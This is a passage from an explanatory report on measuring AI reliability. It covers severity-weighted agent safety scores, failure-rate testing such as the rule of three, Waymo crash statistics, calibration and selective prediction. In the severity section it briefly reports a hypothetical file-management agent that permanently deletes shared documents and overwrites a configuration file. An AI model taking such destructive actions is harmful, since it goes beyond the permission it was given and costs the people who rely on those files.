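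Grading the steps as well is the obvious remedy, but graders can easily prescribe too much. Several of Cuadron and colleagues' corrections replaced a single required sequence of actions with a list of acceptable ones, because the policy allowed more than one. A better specification would list the steps that must come first, such as the identity check, and the actions that must never happen, leaving the rest to the agent. It should also specify when stopping is correct. Pan and colleagues count it as a success if a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person.

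### Weighing errors by the harm they do

Even a perfect oracle gives only a count of wrong outputs, and some wrong outputs matter far more than others. Rabanser and colleagues describe two file-management agents that each complete 80 percent of their tasks. One occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has permanently deleted shared documents and overwritten a configuration file that took engineers hours to reconstruct. An obvious error may also do less damage than a plausible one. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that people notice and reject a system that looks broken, but come to rely on one that seems competent.

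Severity weighting is meant to make the safety score reflect how serious violations are. Rabanser and colleagues give a broken rule a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity, and a task with several broken rules takes the highest weight. Risk is the probability of a violation multiplied by the average weight of the tasks with violations, and the safety score is 1 minus the risk.

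Weighting violations by severity improves on a plain count but can still hide grave failures. Suppose one agent breaks a minor rule in 40 of 100 tasks, and another commits a high-severity violation in 10 of 100. Their risks are 0.40 × 0.25 and 0.10 × 1, which both equal 0.10. One agent on the leaderboard for the 26 sound tasks had a safety score of 0.98. It broke rules in about 3 percent of cases, but its violations had an average weight of 0.75, which means that most of them were serious.

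The weights are part of the problem. The scheme counts a grave violation as much as four minor ones, whereas the FAA's limits for major and catastrophic failure conditions differ by a factor of 10,000. Weighting grave violations more heavily would help, but good performance on small matters could still offset a disaster in any single score. The FAA's separate limits prevent this because a design has to meet all of them.

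The National Academies recommend something similar for learned components. Engineers divide the operational design domain into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing or merging onto an expressway, and require a lower error rate where mistakes do more harm. Failures in rare scenarios barely change the average over all scenarios. If one image in 1,000 shows a child running into the road and the network misses the child in half of those images, its overall accuracy drops by 0.05 percentage points.

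### From a safety target to a miss rate

Setting such a limit means working down from the hazard to the component, and the hard part is how single errors combine. Suppose a car fails to brake in time if its detector misses a pedestrian in three frames in a row, and the detector misses 1 percent of frames. The probability of three misses is

P(1st missed) × P(2nd missed, given the 1st) × P(3rd missed, given the first two)

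If misses are independent, each factor is 0.01 and the product is one in a million. But consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so a network that misses a pedestrian in one frame is likely to miss the same one in the next. The table compares three detectors that each miss 1 percent of frames. An "odd" pedestrian is one the detector never recognises, perhaps someone in a mascot costume.

| Source of the misses | Probability of three misses in a row |
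|---|---|
| All independent | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Half from odd pedestrians (1 person in 200), half independent | about 1 in 200 |
| All from odd pedestrians (1 person in 100) | 1 in 100 |

A test that reports only accuracy per frame gives all three detectors the same score, although the last is 10,000 times more likely than the first to miss three frames in a row.

In a realistic example, Pai derives an acceptable error rate for a network that looks for "No Entry" signs in camera images from an aircraft on the ground. The system alerts the crew if the aircraft approaches a sign. The crew are meant to see the signs themselves, so a faulty alert counts as a minor failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Engineers divide that limit among the possible causes with a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to produce a hazard. In aviation, they normally assign such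 probabilities only to hardware, and control software errors by requiring rigorous development. Pai also assigns a probability to the network's wrong outputs. After an adjustment for the average number of signs per flight, the network's share is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one missed sign in 5,000.

The system examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. It therefore fails if the network misses seven or more. With a miss probability p for each image, and independent misses, the probability of failure is

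P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. At p = 0.124 this equals the target. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, which gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses one image in ten would thus be good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000. The derivation leaves out false alarms, and Pai says that the requirements are too optimistic for that reason.

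Pai also accepts that the 12 images aren't independent, but argues that engineers may still assume independence to set the requirement, provided they don't rely on that assumption to verify that the network meets it. The proviso is essential because a network may miss the same signs in every image. If it misses one sign in ten this way and never misses the others, its miss rate of 0.1 per image meets the requirement, but the system fails to confirm 10 percent of signs, 500 times the target. Pai keeps the target for the whole system as a separate requirement, which engineers have to test directly on complete approaches to signs, counting the 12 images of one sign as a single trial.

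## How much testing supports a failure-rate claim

Pai's sign-detection system is allowed to miss at most one sign in 5,000. Each test has to be a complete approach to a sign, and engineers need about 15,000 approaches without a miss to claim with 95 percent confidence that the system meets this target. The short calculation behind that number works for any component whose failures people can count.

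### Three divided by the number of tests

Engineers call each occasion on which a component has to act a demand. Suppose every demand has the same probability p of ending in failure, and the demands are independent. The probability of getting through n demands without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent confidence limit is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

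(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| At most 1 failure in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands |
| At most 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 demands |
| At most 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million demands |
| At most 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years |

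The 95 percent confidence means that a component with a failure rate above the limit would pass the test less than 5 percent of the time. It is not the probability that this component meets the limit, because that also depends on how probable it was before the test.

A component must be much more reliable than the claim requires if it is to be likely to pass. One with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 demands has only a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 demands without a failure. For a 90 percent chance of passing, its failure rate must be no more than about 1 in 28,500.

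If a failure occurs during testing and the component is left unchanged, the number of tests needed rises only mildly, although Bloomfield and Rushby call it astronomical. Supporting a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 demands with no failures, 4,750 with one and 6,300 with two. Repair adds more testing than this, because if engineers retrain the network to remove the failure, they have a different component and must start the count again.

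### Why nobody can test for one in a billion

A thousand copies of a system, running continuously, would take 342 years to complete three billion hours of testing. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made the classic case that such testing is infeasible in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their example system is allowed to fail in one ten-hour mission out of a billion, or once every 10¹⁰ hours on average. With ten copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114,155 years. With 10,000 copies it would take 114 years, and one failure is too few to estimate a rate well.

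Butler and Finelli also examined whether finding and fixing bugs could shorten the testing time. In an earlier experiment, one program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of repair. Assuming that this trend would continue, they estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

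*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why reliability improves more slowly as repairs continue. The faults that cause the most failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it helps less. After 40 repairs to a command-and-control system, the testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 repairs, it was 70 times. Retraining a network on its own mistakes probably follows the same pattern, because common situations turn up before rare ones.

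Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a clean test implies about the future. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability of a further t hours without failure, after t₀ failure-free hours, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a thousand failure-free hours give only even odds of another thousand. To be 95 percent sure of the next thousand, the observer would first need 19,000 failure-free hours.

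Road deaths are much more frequent than one per billion hours, but still too rare for a test fleet to measure in a reasonable time. RAND's *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving continuously at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would require about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the injury rate was no higher.

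### Tests that resemble use

The rule of three also fails if the demands in the test differ from those in use. Testers have to draw the test demands at random from the operational profile, and Bloomfield and Rushby point out that casually using the system doesn't do this. Suppose 2 percent of a detector's images in service come from unlit roads, where it misses one pedestrian in ten. Those images alone give it a failure rate of one in 500. If the test contains no unlit roads, the detector may still pass 3,000 demands without a failure, and the engineers would wrongly claim one in 1,000.

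The demands must also be independent. Three thousand frames of the same pedestrian are closer to one demand than to 3,000.

The more failures the oracle misses, the weaker the claim. If human graders notice only half of the wrong outputs, n demands with no observed failures support a bound of 6/n. Finally, the system has to stay the same, which rules out both updates and gradual changes within one version, such as a memory that fills up over weeks of operation.

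### Whether software has a failure rate

Some safety engineers object to using failure rates for software at all. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that failure rates apply to hardware, whose parts break at random through wear or radiation. Software doesn't wear out, and its failures are systematic, meaning that they are caused by the design and recur whenever the same conditions do. On this view, engineers learn nothing about the design flaw behind the failures by measuring their rate, and it is a mistake to treat a learned model like an electronic part.

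Butler and Finelli had already answered part of this. They agreed that a program is either correct or incorrect and that nothing in it decays, but they located the randomness in its inputs. The train controller whose stored speed wraps round above 255 kilometres an hour fails every time a train goes faster than that and never otherwise. If trains on one line exceed that speed on one journey in 10,000, the controller's failure rate there is one in 10,000 journeys. On a line where no train goes that fast, its failure rate is zero.

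Engineers therefore can't apply a failure rate from one line to another the way they might reuse a relay's rating. Khlaaf is also right that a rate doesn't identify the flaw. But a designer needs the rate to decide how often a backup must take over, even if a different method is better for finding faults.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at SIL 4, but also states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in some cases but not all, and that when they can, those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

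### Adding a reason to expect no faults

Aircraft makers start with some confidence that a design contains no faults, because they have examined it. Conservative Bayesian inference combines that confidence with a test result. It is conservative because, where the engineers have no evidence, it assumes the worst case that fits what they know.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the result for a team that is 95 percent confident of having no faults: n failure-free hours make another 10n likely. A simplified version of the calculation shows how this works. Let c be the prior confidence that the system has no faults, and suppose that a faulty system fails at some unknown rate λ per hour. After n clean hours, the probability of a failure in the next 10n hours is

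(1 − c) × e^(−λn) × (1 − e^(−10λn)) / [c + (1 − c) × e^(−λn)]

A component with a very high failure rate λ would almost certainly have failed during the test, and one with a very low λ will probably not fail in the next 10n hours. The values in between are the dangerous ones, and the engineers assume that λ has the worst of these values.

| Confidence in no faults before the test | Probability of 10n more clean hours, at worst |
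|---|---|
| 95% | 96% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 10% | 16% |

The observer with no opinion, in Littlewood and Strigini's formula, would put the probability at 1 in 11, or 9 percent.

The table also shows that most of the confidence comes from the prior. A team that is 95 percent sure its system has no faults is already at least 95 percent sure that it won't fail over any period. The n hours of testing raise that to only 96 percent for the next 10n hours. Littlewood and Strigini similarly pointed out that if the goal is a typical time to failure of a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, the testers essentially have to believe that the system meets the goal before they start.

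This belief is very hard to justify for a learned model. An image classifier that gives wrong answers on its own test set certainly has faults, so its c is zero. Engineers could try to define a narrower property that the model might satisfy perfectly, but they would need evidence that it does, and such evidence usually comes from examining the design.

A developer's track record doesn't supply the missing evidence either. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous projects and an observer knows nothing else about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula puts the probability that it will succeed again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that is 92 percent, and the figure applies only if the new project resembles the old ones. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observed that even in conventional engineering,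 the expensive analyses behind claims of extremely improbable accidents often turn out to be wrong.

### Learning in service

A system deployed in stages can start with evidence for its first year of operation, when only a few copies are running, rather than for a billion hours. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, the first year amounts to 10⁵ hours. With the tenfold gain from conservative Bayesian inference, 10⁴ hours of testing are enough to start. If the first year passes without failures, it provides evidence for more hours of operation in the second year, and so on.

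Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies driverless-car safety, criticises this approach when it relies only on tests and accumulated experience. Bloomfield and Rushby say he accepts it when there is justified confidence beforehand. They acknowledge that early users bear a higher risk than later ones, but consider this ethical if the risk is tolerable at every stage.

The criticism applies to learned models. Without a prior, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a fleet with no failures so far even odds of a failure before its total hours double, and a one-in-eight chance of getting through three doublings without one. Staged deployment can still be sensible if the early failures are mild, because a dented bumper may reveal a weakness before it kills anyone. The safety then comes from noticing and correcting those failures rather than from the clean record, which proves little.

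In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop shows how fixing faults can limit the total number of failures across a fleet. If a program contains 20 faults, and engineers permanently remove each one after it first causes a failure, the fleet can't have more than 20 failures, however long it runs. Bloomfield and Rushby report that in Bishop's model the long-run gain from fixing faults is significant even if repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps operating after engineers discover a fault. The model fits neural networks less well because they don't contain a set of separate faults, and retraining to correct one mistake can cause others.

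### Getting more from each test

Accelerated testing feeds a system inputs faster than it would receive them in service, so it saves the most time for systems that receive inputs rarely. Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to observe one failure at the aviation target if each test takes a tenth of a second. The answer is 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, such as a flight controller, and 1.32 years for one that receives a single input a day. A learned model that reads one scan a day could in principle be tested this way, but the hospital would need more than 400 million representative scans, and someone would have to judge the model's output on each.

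Testers can also make the inputs harder, as mechanical engineers do when they overload a beam. Pan and colleagues list deliberate errors, adversarial changes to images, bad weather and broken tools as ways to stress an AI system. But it is difficult to turn the results into a failure rate for ordinary use. A beam that holds twice its normal load will hold the normal load, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that software has no such scale of stress. It fails on particular combinations of events, and an input that looks easy may contain one. Stress tests are therefore better for finding weaknesses and checking that the system recovers than for estimating failure rates.

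In rare-event simulation, engineers estimate a failure rate by running a dangerous situation far more often than it occurs in use and then correcting for the difference. Suppose a child runs into the road in front of a given car once in 10 million miles, and the car hits the child in 2 of 1,000 simulated runs. The estimated collision rate is 10⁻⁷ × 0.002 per mile, or one in 5 billion miles. In the general method, called importance sampling, engineers weight each simulated failure by Pr(x)/Q(x), where Pr(x) is the probability of situation x in use and Q(x) is its probability in the simulation.

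The estimate's accuracy depends on those probabilities. If children actually run out once per million miles, the true rate is ten times higher than the estimate, and running more simulations would not reveal the error. The estimate also leaves out failures in situations that nobody thought to simulate.

Language models allow a different shortcut because they compute probabilities for their outputs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful output, such as help with making a dangerous chemical. A query can have a one-in-a-million chance of producing such an output even if none appears in testing. They found that the highest probabilities in a sample rise predictably as the number of queries grows, which let them forecast behaviour at up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

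Extrapolation improves on counting failures, but it assumes that users' queries resemble the test queries. Also, extrapolating a thousandfold from 3,000 tests would be equivalent to running 3 million, which is enough to support a claimed failure rate of one in a million but not one in a billion.

### Counting by the mile

Large fleets now supply evidence from actual use. Whether that evidence supports a failure rate depends on the exposure, meaning the miles, hours or demands in which the failures occurred. Pan and colleagues show why in their re-analysis of 479 disengagement records from California between December 2017 and November 2019. A disengagement occurs when a self-driving test car leaves autonomous mode.

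| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Change per month in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because its cars drove about 2.7 million miles and Zoox's only about 98,000.

Clustered disengagements make the trends less certain. If events are independent and occur at a steady rate per mile, the variance of the monthly counts equals their average, as in a Poisson distribution. The variance of Waymo's counts around their trend was about twice that, perhaps because a difficult route or a bad software version produced several disengagements in the same month. Events with twice the variance of independent ones carry roughly half the information, so Pan and colleagues widened the standard errors by a factor of about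 √2. Before this correction, there was weak evidence that Waymo had improved. Afterward, its improvement was indistinguishable from zero, while the improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remained.

Disengagement counts are also a poor substitute for crash counts. A cautious test driver may take over when nothing is wrong, and a hazard the driver doesn't notice leaves no record.

Exposure matters just as much for crash reports. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that US driverless vehicles had 9.4 reported incidents per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025, while their mileage rose 3.3-fold. The number of incidents therefore nearly doubled even though the rate fell. Part of the fall may come from a rule change. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) explains that, from June 2025, the federal regulator no longer required reports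 of many trivial contacts.

### What the driverless miles support

Waymo publishes the largest record of driving with no human at the wheel. Its *Safety Impact* pages list 271.3 million such miles up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
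| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The human benchmark comes from police records of passenger-vehicle crashes in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts it to match where in each city its cars drive most, and raises the injury-crash benchmark to account for the estimated 32 percent of those crashes that go unreported.

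The reduction varies by type of crash. At the human rate, the fleet would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but it had 15. For rear-end crashes, where a driverless car can do less to avoid being hit from behind, the figures are 169 and 88.

These are the company's own comparisons, so an independent check is valuable. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, read the official descriptions of 736 crashes of highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, in order to exclude the trivial scrapes that driverless-car companies must report and human drivers usually don't. The judgement is subjective, though at least two of the three researchers had to agree, or all three had to settle the case by discussion.

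Waymo's driverless cars had 64 police-reported crashes in about 50 million miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Human drivers in the same areas had 900,509 in about 222 billion miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 per million miles, which makes Waymo's 68 percent lower. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, close to the company's own figure.

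Waymo has driven too few miles in Austin to support a firm comparison with human drivers there. Its crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin. Collision Repair Mag reports that Austin contributed only about 555,000 miles. At the overall human rate, that distance would produce about two crashes, so one crash more or less would change Austin's rate by about half.

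The difference in San Francisco is harder to explain by chance. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes there, and the institute reports 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes. The two analyses cover different years and kinds of crash. The institute also compared the taxis with human driving across the whole urban area, while Waymo's benchmark gives extra weight to the streets its taxis use most. If those are busy central streets, where all drivers crash more often, the area-wide comparison understates the taxis' benefit. Both analyses found fewer crashes, but the size of the reduction depends on which human drivers the taxis are compared with.

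Insurance claims avoid the problem of police reporting. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers in general. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

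The evidence is strong for ordinary injury crashes on these cities' surface streets, because it rests on well over 100 events and on several methods with consistent results. One bias remains because driverless cars often travel empty, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes, so fewer people are there to be hurt. That bias can't explain the drop of more than 80 percent in injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists.

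There is less evidence on serious injuries, but it is still convincing. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. For three observed crashes, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the expected number is 7.8, which is still 87 percent below the benchmark. The count may be missing a few cases because Waymo adds a crash to this category only after obtaining the police report.

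These results don't carry over to other roads or other companies. Neither comparison includes freeways, which account for 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the institute's study, and Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Most of Waymo's competitors publish little or no mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all operators, which doesn't show how often crashes happen. Waymo's mileage is also weak evidence about a fault that affects the whole fleet at once, such as a bad update, because millions of miles on one software version amount to a single trial of that event.

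The largest gap in Waymo's evidence is on deaths, which it groups with serious injuries instead of publishing a separate rate. Its total of 271.3 million miles is close to RAND's 275 million, but that threshold assumes no deaths. With no deaths over Waymo's total, the data would support an upper limit of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the human rate across all US roads. A single death would raise the limit to 1.7. The rule of three also assumes an unchanged system, whereas Waymo's software and territory have changed throughout. Showing a death rate one tenth of the human rate would take about 2.75 billion miles without a death. Waymo's cars covered roughly 50 million miles between March and June 2026, and at that pace they would need about 12 more years.

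## Predicting which outputs will be wrong

Even a precise failure rate for a component doesn't show which of its outputs are wrong. If a hospital's model misreads 85 of every 1,000 scans, its doctors would like a warning on those 85 so that a radiologist can read them. Such a warning is usually based on a confidence score, which estimates how likely each output is to be correct.

### Scoring the scores

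Let cᵢ be the confidence on case i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong. Rabanser and colleagues applied three standard measures to their agents:

- Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and results. Testers sort the N cases into groups of similar confidence and compute Σ (n_b/N) × |ȳ_b − c̄_b|, where group b has n_b cases, an average confidence of c̄_b and a share ȳ_b of right outputs. Zero is perfect.
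- Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right output has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It equals the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of right outputs above a threshold against the share of wrong outputs above it, for every possible threshold. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.
- The Brier score is the average of (cᵢ − yᵢ)². Zero is perfect. It reflects both calibration and discrimination, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability.

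The table compares three models that are each right on 80 cases out of 100.

| Confidence the model gives | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every case | 0 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 95% on 80 cases (76 right), 20% on the other 20 (4 right) | 0 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 60% on every right output, 55% on every wrong one | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

The model that always gives 80 percent is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for deciding which cases to refer to a person, because the hospital would have to refer all of them or none. The model that gives 60 or 55 percent is badly calibrated and has the worst Brier score, but referring every case below 58 percent would catch all its mistakes.

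Poor calibration is also easier to fix than scores that don't separate right outputs from wrong ones. If testers find that outputs scored 60 percent are always right and those scored 55 percent are always wrong, they can replace the scores with 100 and 0 percent. Replacing scores doesn't help identify the wrong outputs when every output has the same score.

### Answering only some of the cases

In selective prediction, the system uses the component's output when the confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise defers to a person or a backup. Raising the threshold lowers the share of cases answered and, if the scores discriminate well, the error rate on them. (Researchers often call the share answered "coverage", a word with a different meaning for prediction sets, which contain several candidate answers.)

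Suppose the hospital's model gives each scan one of five confidence levels and is perfectly calibrated. The last two columns show what happens if the hospital accepts scans at that row's level and above.

| Confidence | Scans | Misread | Share answered | Error rate on those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 5 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 95% | 200 | 10 | 70% | 2.1% |
| 90% | 100 | 10 | 80% | 3.1% |
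| 80% | 100 | 20 | 90% | 5.0% |
| 60% | 100 | 40 | 100% | 8.5% |

The best threshold depends on how much a mistake costs compared with a referral. If a misread scan costs 15 times as much as a referral, accepting an output with confidence p has an expected cost of 15 × (1 − p), and a referral costs 1. Accepting is cheaper when p is above 1 − 1/15, or 93.3 percent, so the hospital should accept the top two levels. The 300 referrals and 15 mistakes then cost a total of 525. Accepting everything would cost 1,275 and referring everything 1,000, assuming the radiologist is always right.

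This calculation treats the confidence as a probability, so the confidence must be calibrated. If the model were right on only 90 percent of the scans it marked 95 percent, the hospital would accept scans it should refer.

A system that defers also needs a fallback, such as a radiologist or, where people react too slowly, a second sensor. The error rate on the accepted cases must also be tested separately. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of at most one error in 1,000 takes 3,000 accepted scans without a mistake. If the system accepts half the scans, the test requires about 6,000 in total.

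### Signals from the model itself

The simplest confidence score for a classifier is the probability it computes for its chosen label. For a language model, multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, so four tokens at 90 percent each give 66 percent. But this is the probability of one particular wording. If a model is asked where Feynman was born and splits its probability evenly between "Queens, New York" and "New York City", each answer looks doubtful even though the model consistently names the same city.

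Zhou, Casares and colleagues point out in *Predictable artificial intelligence* that such token-by-token estimates can't reliably forecast, before a long task starts, whether it will succeed. They also report that language models were becoming better calibrated until further training on human preferences made their calibration significantly worse.

Users can instead ask a language model to state its confidence, which works even when the provider doesn't reveal probabilities. In the Princeton study, this gave better calibration in recent models but not reliably better discrimination.

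Disagreement between samples is a third signal. An engineer runs the same question ten times with random sampling, groups answers that mean the same thing, and uses the largest group's share as the confidence. If seven runs agree, the confidence is 70 percent. This takes ten times the compute of a single run, and deciding which answers mean the same thing may require another model. Mehta's results showed that disagreement helps predict which outputs will be wrong.

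### Guessing instead of declining

A model can also act on its uncertainty by declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions whose current version has 3,000, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the firm's "hallucination rate" is the share on which it guessed instead of declining. This rate is easily mistaken for the share of the model's answers that are wrong.

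Leading models differ widely on this measure. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave guessing rates of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's rate had earlier fallen from 92 to 51 percent with the release of GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

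The firm's overall scores for the two Gemini models match the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If the same holds for Claude Opus 5.5, its score of 48 and its guessing rate imply an accuracy of about 65 percent.

| Model | Right, of all questions | Guessing rate | Questions answered | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 50% | about 4% |
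| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 63% | about 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 83% | about 21% |

This is also selective prediction, but the model chooses the threshold. Claude Opus 5.5 gets the most questions right, but about one in five of its answers is wrong. Argon is better than Carbon if a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as a right answer does good. Claude Opus 5.5 is better than Carbon only if a wrong answer does less than about 60 percent as much harm as a right answer does good.

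A low guessing rate doesn't show that a model knows much, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In an earlier Artificial Analysis listing, *All evaluations*, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1 percent.

The differences probably have as much to do with training as with ability. Artificial Analysis (2025) explained when it introduced the test that grading that rewards right answers and doesn't penalise wrong ones favours models that attempt every question, which gives companies a reason to train them that way. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Claude Fable 5.2, so a general lack of knowledge can't explain its high guessing rate.

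### Inputs unlike the training data

Engineers can also check the input, and distrust the output if the input is unlike anything in the training data. An image classifier's probabilities are a poor guide to this, because softmax makes them add up to 100 percent even when none of the labels fits the picture. Suppose a network has only the labels "car", "bicycle" and "pedestrian", and it is given a picture of a moose. If the labels' scores are 6, 1 and 0, softmax gives "car" a probability of 99 percent.

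A common alternative measures distance. Near the end of its calculation, a classifier has turned the image into a list of numbers called features. Engineers record the average μ of each feature over the training images, and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features vary and which ones rise and fall together. For a new image with features x, the Mahalanobis distance is

d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

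Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.9. An image that is two standard deviations above average on both has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1 from the training mean. An image that is two standard deviations above average on one and two below on the other has a distance of 8.9. Neither value is unusual alone, but the combination almost never occurs in the training data.

The engineers then choose the distance at which the detector raises an alarm. Even a good detector raises many false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the ordinary ones. Out of 100,000 images, it flags 90 unfamiliar ones and 4,995 ordinary ones, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms are for unfamiliar images. Many of those alarms may also be needless, because a network can correctly label a car of an unusual colour.

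The missed failures are a more serious problem. A network can be wrong even when its input resembles the training data. ImageNet's test and training photographs come from the same collection, and the best network in the National Academies' comparison still got 3 percent of the test photographs wrong. Such errors can happen because two classes look alike or because the picture doesn't contain enough information to tell them apart.

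A distance based on the network's own features can also repeat the network's mistake. The classifier that used snow to recognise bears would probably give a dog in snow similar features to a bear, so the distance would not flag the dog as unusual. The altered school bus that AlexNet labelled an ostrich looked ordinary to people too. Engineers can build detectors for either problem once they know about it, but, as the National Academies warned, they have to guess how future inputs will differ. Checking inputs one at a time can also miss a gradual change across a deployment.

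### Forecasting success from the task

A separate predictor can forecast success without using the component's confidence. Zhou and colleagues call the study of such forecasts "Predictable AI", and argue that designers should put predictability ahead of performance. They imagine six self-driving systems that each complete 62.5 percent of journeys safely. One of them fails only on winding roads, so its owner can plan around the failures. The owner of another can't tell which trips to avoid, because its failures have no simple relation to the road or the fog.

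They define a system's unpredictability as the lowest expected Brier score, or similar loss, that any predictor in a given family can reach. Better predictors can lower this score only up to a point. If a component succeeds at random with probability 0.7 each time it runs on an input, the best forecast is 0.7, and its expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. For the same reason, no predictor can forecast which runs will fail for an agent like B, which has the same chance of success on every task.

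#### Assessors and task demands

An assessor is a model trained on records of another model's successes and failures. Zhou and colleagues describe one for the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which software agents find their way to a reward in a simulated arena. Forecasting the overall success rate every time gave a Brier score of 0.248 (lower is better). Using each agent's own success rate reduced the score to 0.176. Adding the reward's size, distance and position reduced it to 0.154, and using every recorded feature reduced it to 0.148. Most of the improvement therefore came from knowing which agent was running, and most of the rest came from those three facts about the task.

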